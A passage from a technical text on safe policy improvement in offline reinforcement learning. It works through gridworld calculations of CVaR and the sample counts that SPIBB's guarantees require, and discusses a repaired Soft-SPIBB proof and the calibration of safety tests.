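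The posterior does better here. With a prior count of 1 for each of the four possible next cells, the estimated chance that "left" reaches the goal is 40%, and the probability that it is at least as good as the true 75% for "right" is only 5%. But the low estimate comes from the prior, and with prior counts of 0.1, the same single success gives an estimate of 79%. For an action that doesn't appear in the log, the posterior is the same as the prior.

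Analysts should repeat the calculation with several reasonable priors. If the probability of degradation changes a lot, the log doesn't contain enough evidence to determine it. The prior is much harder to identify for neural networks. Koul and colleagues tried adding fixed random networks to make the models disagree more where data are scarce, but found no large and consistent benefit from most of the variations they tested. They also cite Kostrikov and Nachum's finding that bootstrap intervals tend to be overconfident when the sample is small or covers the relevant behaviour poorly.

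Training adds to the danger because it favors high estimates. In *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, for example, Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026) took finished policies for simulated robots and shifted each action in the direction that increased a value estimate learned from the log. The shifted policy beat the original in three of twelve settings and fell more than 100 points below it in seven. Hossain and colleagues explain that the estimates were reliable for the kind of actions in the log, but the shift moved the policies away from those actions. They could see the collapse because they had the simulator, whereas an operator with only the log would have seen the estimated value go up.

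Evaluating on a separate part of the log doesn't help with actions that are rare in both parts. SPIBB copies the baseline on those actions, so errors in their estimated values largely cancel when the new policy is compared with the baseline. This makes the rule useful even to someone who doesn't trust SPIBB's guarantee.

### The spread of episodes under a new policy

Importance weights can also estimate the whole distribution of returns. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, estimate the share of the new policy's episodes that end at or below x by adding up the weights of the logged episodes with returns up to x and dividing by the number of episodes. Five invented gridworld episodes show the calculation:

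| Logged return | Weight | Estimated share at or below this return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.1 | 2% |
| 0.35 | 0.4 | 10% |
| 0.40 | 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.45 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 0.60 | 2.5 | 100% |

The average return in the log is 0.40, and the estimated average under the new policy is 0.507. The 10th percentile is 0.35, the lowest return at which the cumulative share reaches 10%. The 10%-CVaR is (0.02 × 0.20 + 0.08 × 0.35)/0.10 = 0.32.

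At the 5% level the percentile is still 0.35, but the published formula for CVaR includes all the weight at or below the percentile, 10% in this case, and divides by only 5%. The result is 0.64, higher than any return in the log. With the correction for ties given earlier, the result is 0.29. With thousands of episodes of similar weight the error is negligible, but a single episode with a very large weight can make it large again.

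To get guaranteed bounds, Chandak and colleagues choose several return levels and compute a confidence interval for the share of episodes below each, using bounds like HCPI's. They split the allowed error probability among the intervals. Because this share never falls as the return level rises, the intervals combine into a band that contains the entire true curve with the chosen confidence. The lowest average, percentile and CVaR consistent with the band are lower bounds that all hold together with that confidence.

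Tests included a simulator of diabetes treatment and a recommendation task. The estimates were accurate, but the guaranteed bounds for CVaR and variance needed more data than those for the median. Bootstrap bounds were much tighter but not guaranteed. When users' interests changed over time, bounds that ignored the change failed to contain the true future distribution. Like HCPI, the method needs known action probabilities and good coverage, and the variance of its estimates can grow exponentially with episode length.

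These percentiles describe episodes, not runs, so they can look bad even for a policy that beats the baseline on average, like the shortcut in the driving example. To judge the risk of degradation, the operator should compare the band's lower bound on the average with the baseline's performance. Software such as *SCOPE-RL* (2023) calls for the same caution, because the CVaR it estimates from the log and plots for each candidate policy is also over episodes.

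### Scoring the selection procedure

Many companies use the log only to draw up a shortlist, and then try the shortlisted policies on real users in an A/B test. The risk then includes the harm done during the test. Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation*, propose a score for estimators used in this way. If an estimator selects k policies,

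SharpeRatio@k = (best true performance among the k − baseline's performance) / standard deviation of the k true performances

SharpeRatio@k is named after the Sharpe ratio, which investors use to compare a portfolio's return with its volatility. In a constructed example, estimator X undervalues some good policies and estimator Y overvalues some bad ones. Both have the same mean squared error (11.3) and the same rank correlation with the true policy values (0.413), and both rank the best policy first. X gets the higher SharpeRatio@3 because only Y includes bad policies in its top three.

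Kiyohara and colleagues then compared five estimators on seven simulated tasks, with ten candidate policies and ten random seeds per task. The best estimator by SharpeRatio@5 differed from the best by rank correlation in 36 of the 70 trials, from the best by mean squared error in 42, and from the best by regret (the gap between the best policy and the one ranked first) in 59. In Mountain Car, the estimator with the lowest error and regret had the worst policies on its shortlist when the shortlist contained more than three. The ratio was unstable for shortlists of three or fewer policies, so they recommend testing at least four policies online.

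The standard deviation is a questionable measure of harm because it also penalizes differences among good policies. For example, with a baseline of 0.40, one shortlist of three policies might have true performances of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.41, and another 0.60, 0.50 and 0.39. The first is at least as good in every position and has no policy below the baseline, but its ratio is lower (2.23 versus 2.33).

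A person responsible for the users in the A/B test needs to know what share of the selected policies perform worse than the baseline. SharpeRatio@k doesn't measure this share, but an experimenter who has the true performances can count it. For k = 1, the share is the degradation rate of the selection procedure, with a tie whenever the estimator ranks the baseline first. Kiyohara and colleagues also plot the worst performance on each shortlist against the baseline, which shows how severe the damage would be.

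Computing any of these scores requires knowing the true performance of every candidate, so they come from simulated tasks. They can help an operator choose an estimator, but a 3% degradation rate on simulated robots isn't an estimate of the risk in a hospital.

The hospital can get closer to its own problem by drawing environments from the posterior and treating each one as the truth for one run. In each environment, it runs the baseline to simulate a log of the original size, then applies its complete procedure to that log, including the choice of settings and the final test. It scores the returned policy in the same environment. A thousand runs give a degradation rate, percentiles and a CVaR for the procedure as a whole. The results still depend on the prior wherever the real log has little data. If the degradation rate is 2% under one reasonable prior and 20% under another, more simulated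 runs won't resolve the difference. The hospital has to collect data on the actions responsible for it, or keep using those actions as the baseline does.

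## Comparing the measured risk with a guaranteed bound

A hospital with one log and no prior it trusts might prefer a method with a guarantee. The SPIBB theorem of Laroche and colleagues, for example, limits the probability of losing more than ζ to δ. It covers every environment with a finite number of states, including the hospital's own if the Markov model fits. The hospital needs no simulator and only has to know the baseline's action probabilities.

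A benchmark result applies more narrowly than a guaranteed bound. If a method shows no degradation in 100,000 gridworld runs, its true degradation rate is below 0.003% with 95% confidence, but only for that grid, baseline, log size and setting. This doesn't establish safety in untested environments. An experiment can prove a method unsafe, because frequent collapses in one environment are enough. It can also expose a faulty proof, if losses exceed ζ in clearly more than a fraction δ of the runs.

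The benchmark estimates the risk, while the theorem only gives an upper bound on it. That bound may be far above the actual risk, and may be too high to be useful.

### What the basic theory requires

Laroche and colleagues start from an earlier theorem by Petrik and colleagues. It allows the operator to deploy the optimal policy of the estimated MDP if every state-action pair appears in the log at least N times, where

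N ≥ 8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln(2|X||A|2^|X| / δ)

Here |X| is the number of states, |A| the number of actions, γ the discount factor and V the largest possible absolute value of the return. The gridworld has 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95 and V = 1. With ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the calculation is:

1. The first factor is 8 / (0.01 × 0.0025) = 320,000.
2. The logarithm is ln(200/0.05) + 25 ln 2 = 8.29 + 17.33 = 25.62.
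3. The product is about 8.2 million observations of every action in every cell.

In practice, Laroche and colleagues used thresholds of 5 to 20. If the baseline visits a cell once per trajectory and takes some action there 1% of the time, collecting 8.2 million observations of that action requires 820 million trajectories, while the largest log in the gridworld experiments had 10,000.

Accepting a lower confidence hardly reduces the count. Even with δ = 0.5, when the guarantee need only hold with probability 0.5, the count is 7.5 million. The tolerance and the discount factor matter much more. Halving ζ quadruples the count, and the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 400 here, allows for errors in the transition probabilities that build up over a horizon of about 20 steps. The term 2^|X| appears because the proof bounds the error for every possible group of next cells at once, and 25 cells form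 about 33 million groups.

The theorem also keeps the new policy within ζ of the optimal policy, not just of the baseline. In the gridworld, where the optimum is 0.6, ζ = 0.1 guarantees a performance of at least 0.5, compared with the baseline's 0.4. With ζ = 0.2, the new policy would still be at least as good as the baseline, and the count would fall to 2 million.

### The guarantee at the thresholds people use

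SPIBB needs enough data only for the actions whose probabilities it changes, since it copies the baseline elsewhere. The price is a larger constant. Its theorem gives

ζ = 4V/(1 − γ) × √((2/N∧) × ln(2|X||A|2^|X| / δ)) − estimated gain

where the estimated gain is the new policy's advantage over the baseline in the estimated MDP. An operator who plans the log in advance doesn't know this gain and has to assume it is zero. The required count is then 32.8 million, four times the basic figure. If the gain turns out to be 0.15, 5.2 million is enough.

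With N∧ = 20, the first term of the formula is 128, so the theorem guarantees with 95% confidence that the new policy performs at most about 128 below the baseline. This excludes nothing, because the baseline in this grid performs at 0.4 and no policy can perform below 0, which limits the shortfall to 0.4 anyway. Without an estimated gain, the guarantee becomes informative only at about 2 million observations per changed action.

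The theorem therefore does not explain SPIBB's good tail results in the gridworld, although the theorem and the results both follow from the same rule. Laroche and colleagues blur this distinction when they discuss the random problems with a strong baseline, where the 1%-CVaR fell to a normalized performance of about −0.5. They write that the theory predicts this loss because it allows a loss of ζ. But with 50 states and a threshold of 10, the formula allows a loss of more than 200, so any result would have been consistent with it.

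### Tighter bounds

Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, remove the term 2^|X|. Their proof replaces each action with a series of yes-or-no questions. In the gridworld, "right" has four outcomes, and the questions are:

1. Did the agent go right? (75%)
2. If not, did it go up? (10/25, or 40%)
3. If not, did it go down? (10/15, or 67%) Otherwise it went left.

The chance of going left is still 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.33 = 5%, and the intermediate questions carry no reward and no discounting, so every policy keeps its performance. But each question has only two answers, and a proof can bound the error of a two-way split without considering millions of groups of cells. There are more questions than there were actions, which increases the logarithm, but by far less than 2^|X| did. The conversion happens only in the proof, so an operator runs SPIBB as before, but with a smaller N∧.

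A second version replaces the general inequality for estimation errors with the beta distribution, which describes the uncertainty about a single probability more exactly. For the gridworld with the same ζ and δ as before, the formulas give these counts:

| Guarantee | Applies to | Observations per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Basic theory | every pair | 8.2 million |
| SPIBB | changed pairs only | 32.8 million |
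| SPIBB, yes-or-no questions | changed pairs only | 18.3 million |
| SPIBB, beta distribution | changed pairs only | 13.3 million |

The reduction grows with the number of states, because SPIBB's original count rises roughly in proportion to that number and the new counts rise only with its logarithm. Wienhöft and colleagues report a tenfold reduction for around a hundred states, but their formulas give a factor of about 4.8 at that size and reach 10 at around 250 states. In a small grid, simple knowledge of the environment reduces the count by as much. If the operator knows that an action can lead to at most four cells, the 2^25 in SPIBB's original formula becomes 2^4 and the count drops to 14.2 million.

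Wienhöft and colleagues acknowledge that the sample counts their bounds require are still infeasible. For their experiments, they chose an ordinary SPIBB threshold, computed the corresponding ζ, and then ran SPIBB with the lower threshold that their bounds allow for the same ζ. In the gridworld, the beta version began to improve on the baseline with logs about half as large. This is a useful gain in data efficiency, but the guarantee the two thresholds share may be too loose to be informative. A threshold of 100 under the old bound and one of 56 under the yes-or-no bound both allow a loss of 57, and an operator who picked 56 by hand would have got the same result.

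Engelen and colleagues apply the unchanged beta bound to pooled counts. If all actions in the gridworld could share one count, 13.3 million observations would be enough for the whole grid, instead of being required for each action. At about 18 steps per trajectory, that is still about 740,000 trajectories.

For their experiments, Engelen and colleagues report the allowed loss at δ = 0.05. In the 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors, it is 41.36 with a threshold of 200 and 19.09 with a threshold of 1,000. They note that all the losses they observed stayed within the allowed amount, but larger losses were hardly possible in this game. Each round's reward is between −1 and 1, so no two results can differ by more than 40. Expected returns differ even less. The opponent plays one move with probability 0.4 and the other two with probability 0.3 each, so the best policy gains about 0.1 per round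 and the worst loses about 0.1. That is a difference of about 4 over 20 rounds, and even the smaller allowed loss of 19.09 is almost five times that.

### The error in the Soft-SPIBB proof

Soft-SPIBB, which gives each state a budget for policy changes, had better lower-tail results than SPIBB in most of the published comparisons. Nadjahi and colleagues presented it as provably safe, and Simão and colleagues repeated the claim. Scholl and colleagues later showed that the proof depends on an assumption that fails in very simple environments.

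Nadjahi and colleagues assumed that the expected uncertainty of the next state-action pair is at most κ times that of the current one, for some κ below 1/γ. A pair's uncertainty is proportional to 1/√n, where n is its count in the log. With γ = 0.95, expected uncertainty can therefore grow by at most about 5% per step.

Suppose a state has one action, which leads to one of two end states with equal probability. After 100 visits to the first state, each end state has been visited about 50 times, so the uncertainty rises from 1/√100 = 0.10 to 1/√50 = 0.14, an increase of 41%. An uneven split makes the average increase larger, and more data doesn't help because the ratio stays the same. With m equally likely outcomes, uncertainty grows by a factor of at least √m. Data thin out wherever paths branch, so the problem also arises outside contrived examples. Scholl and colleagues checked the random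 problems that Nadjahi and colleagues had used. For discount factors above 0.6, which include the benchmark's own 0.95, they found no baseline and log that satisfied the assumption for every pair.

This doesn't make Soft-SPIBB dangerous, because its measured tails are as good as before. But those measurements are now the only evidence that it is safe.

For the repair, Scholl and colleagues took up another theorem from the original paper, which doesn't need the faulty assumption but requires the new policy to be "advantageous". In every state, the actions it chooses must have at least as high an average estimated value as the baseline's actions. Soft-SPIBB never enforced this. The corrected method, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, adds it as a constraint. It also estimates each action's value under the baseline by averaging the returns that followed that action in the log, because the inequality in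 the proof applies to averages of independent observations and not to values computed from an estimated MDP. The argument then has four steps:

1. The difference in performance between the two policies is a sum over the states that the new policy visits. Each term multiplies the changes in action probabilities by the baseline's true action values.
2. Replacing the true values with the logged averages causes an error of at most εG per state, where ε is the budget and G the largest absolute return.
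3. The part that uses the logged averages can't be negative, because the policy is advantageous.
4. The discounted number of visits to all states adds up to 1/(1 − γ), so the total loss is at most εG/(1 − γ), with probability at least 1 − δ.

For a maximum loss of 0.1 in the gridworld, ε has to be 0.005. The error term of an action logged n times is √((2/n) × ln(2|X||A|/δ)), or about 4.07/√n. Moving all of the probability from one action to another therefore requires 2.7 million observations of each action, while moving 10 percentage points requires about 27,000. A soft constraint can allow small changes under a meaningful guarantee with much less data than SPIBB needs for any change.

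The repaired proof itself assumes that the returns averaged for each pair are independent. Two visits to the same pair in one trajectory share most of their later rewards, so a real log meets this condition only approximately.

### Testing a guarantee that excludes something

*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, the extended version of the paper, is unusual in that it chooses settings where the guarantee is informative and then measures the tail of the performance distribution. Its environment, Wet Chicken, is a river of 25 cells that ends in a waterfall. A boat earns more the closer it stays to the edge, and starts again upstream if it goes over. The baseline policy scores 29.5 and the optimal policy scores 43.1.

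The experiment left out SPIBB because, according to the paper, an allowed loss of 8 would have required a threshold of 1,832,114. (That figure corresponds to δ = 0.95. For the stated δ of 0.05, the formula gives 2.07 million.) The experiment included two versions of the repaired Soft-SPIBB, one with the error term above and one with a term that shrinks when the logged returns vary little. It also included DUIPI, which estimates the variance of each action value and penalizes uncertain actions. Each cell gives the 1%-CVaR over 10,000 runs, followed by the guaranteed performance.

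| Steps in the log | Repaired Soft-SPIBB | With variance term | DUIPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 / 21.5 | 29.6 / 21.5 | 29.7 / 25.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 / 21.5 | 30.9 / 21.5 | 30.1 / 29.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 / 21.5 | 35.4 / 21.5 | 38.0 / 37.6 |

The guaranteed level for Soft-SPIBB is barely above 20.7, the score of a boat moving at random, but the measured tail never falls below the baseline. The bounds had to hold in 99% of runs and held in all of them, so the paper suggests they may be too loose. With a million steps, tightening the guarantee to 25.5 lowered the first version's tail from 32.1 to 30.9, because a smaller budget allows fewer improvements.

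DUIPI's bound is much closer to its measured tail, but it isn't proven in the same sense, because it leaves out correlations between state-action pairs and assumes that action values are normally distributed.

### Methods without a proof that do better

Π≤b-SPIBB, the relaxed variant, has no guarantee, but its measured risk was lower than the strict version's in most of the original experiments. This can happen because a proof has to cover even the environments where dropping a rare action is a mistake, and benchmarks with sensible baselines contain few of them.

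Scholl and colleagues applied the same idea to Soft-SPIBB. Their Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB counts only increases in an action's probability against its budget. It also has no safety proof, but over 10,000 runs it had the best average and 1%-CVaR of the SPIBB family on both the random problems and Wet Chicken. The provably safe version performed slightly worse than the unrepaired Soft-SPIBB on the random problems.

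The provable version's benchmark scores came from settings that void its guarantee. Scholl and colleagues ran it with δ = 1, which is a confidence of zero, and ε = 1 or 2, after searching for the best performance. Those scores therefore don't show how a provably safe configuration performs. The guarantee and the measured tail belong in the same table only if they come from the same settings, as in the later Wet Chicken experiment.

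### When the error rate is lower than it needs to be

When an operator permits a 5% risk and a method errs in only 0.1% of cases, the method usually achieves the lower rate by requiring stronger evidence, which also makes it reject more good policies. Suppose a candidate's true gain is three standard errors. A test with an error rate of exactly 5% accepts it 91% of the time. A test that really operates at 0.1% accepts it 46% of the time, so the operator keeps the worse policy in more than half of the cases. The degradation rate doesn't count these missed improvements, even though in a hospital they leave patients with worse care.

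In *CSPI-MT*, Cho and colleagues define a measure for this mismatch:

calibration error = |probability of adopting a worse policy − permitted error level|

With δ = 5%, a method that adopts a worse policy in 1% of cases and one that does so in 9% of cases both have a calibration error of 4 percentage points. The first wastes data and the second breaks the safety requirement, so an evaluator should report the direction of the error as well as its size.

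Cho and colleagues try to use more of the permitted error in choosing a cutoff score for treatment. Their methods split the data as HCPI does, but they use a regression model of the outcomes to remove noise from the estimated difference. CSPI tests the cutoff with the highest product of estimated gain and estimated chance of passing. CSPI-MT tests several cutoffs, starting with the one most likely to pass and adding others with larger estimated gains as long as all of them still seem likely to pass. Its threshold accounts for the correlation between cutoffs, so it is less strict than a Bonferroni correction.

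Both guarantees are asymptotic, so they bound the error rate by δ only in the limit of unlimited data. They give no bound for a log of finite size, and only an experiment can show whether a particular log is large enough.

The experiments used permitted error levels (δ) from 1% to 20%, with 500 simulations at each level. In two synthetic problems and one based on a French trial of job counselling, at least half of the cutoffs were better than the baseline, but HCPI with a finite-sample bound found no improvements. The best cutoff in the first synthetic problem gains 0.5. With the bound Cho and colleagues used, the test data would need to include more than 100,000 people to reduce the safety margin to 0.5. At δ = 5%, CSPI and CSPI-MT adopted a new policy more than twice as often as HCPI with a t-test in the synthetic problems, and 50% more often in the counselling problem.

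In a third synthetic problem, treatment harmed people on average whatever their score, and the baseline treated nobody, so any change was a degradation. Picking the cutoff with the highest estimated gain went wrong more than 80% of the time. CSPI, CSPI-MT and both versions of HCPI stayed below the permitted level throughout. (The text gives a sample size of 12,000 for this test and the figure caption gives 2,000.)

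But in the third problem, all four methods had similar calibration errors, including the finite-sample HCPI, which never found an improvement in the other problems. The experiments therefore show that the new methods find more improvements without exceeding the permitted risk, but not that their error rates are closer to δ. The third problem is poorly suited to showing this, because an exact 5% test reaches an error rate of 5% only if the candidate and the baseline are practically equal. If the candidate is worse by one standard error, the same test accepts it 0.4% of the time.

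A low degradation rate can come from an overcautious test or from candidates that are easy to reject. To tell which, an evaluator can build a benchmark where the only candidate is very slightly worse than the baseline. An exact test will accept that candidate in a fraction of runs close to δ, and an overcautious test will accept it in far fewer.
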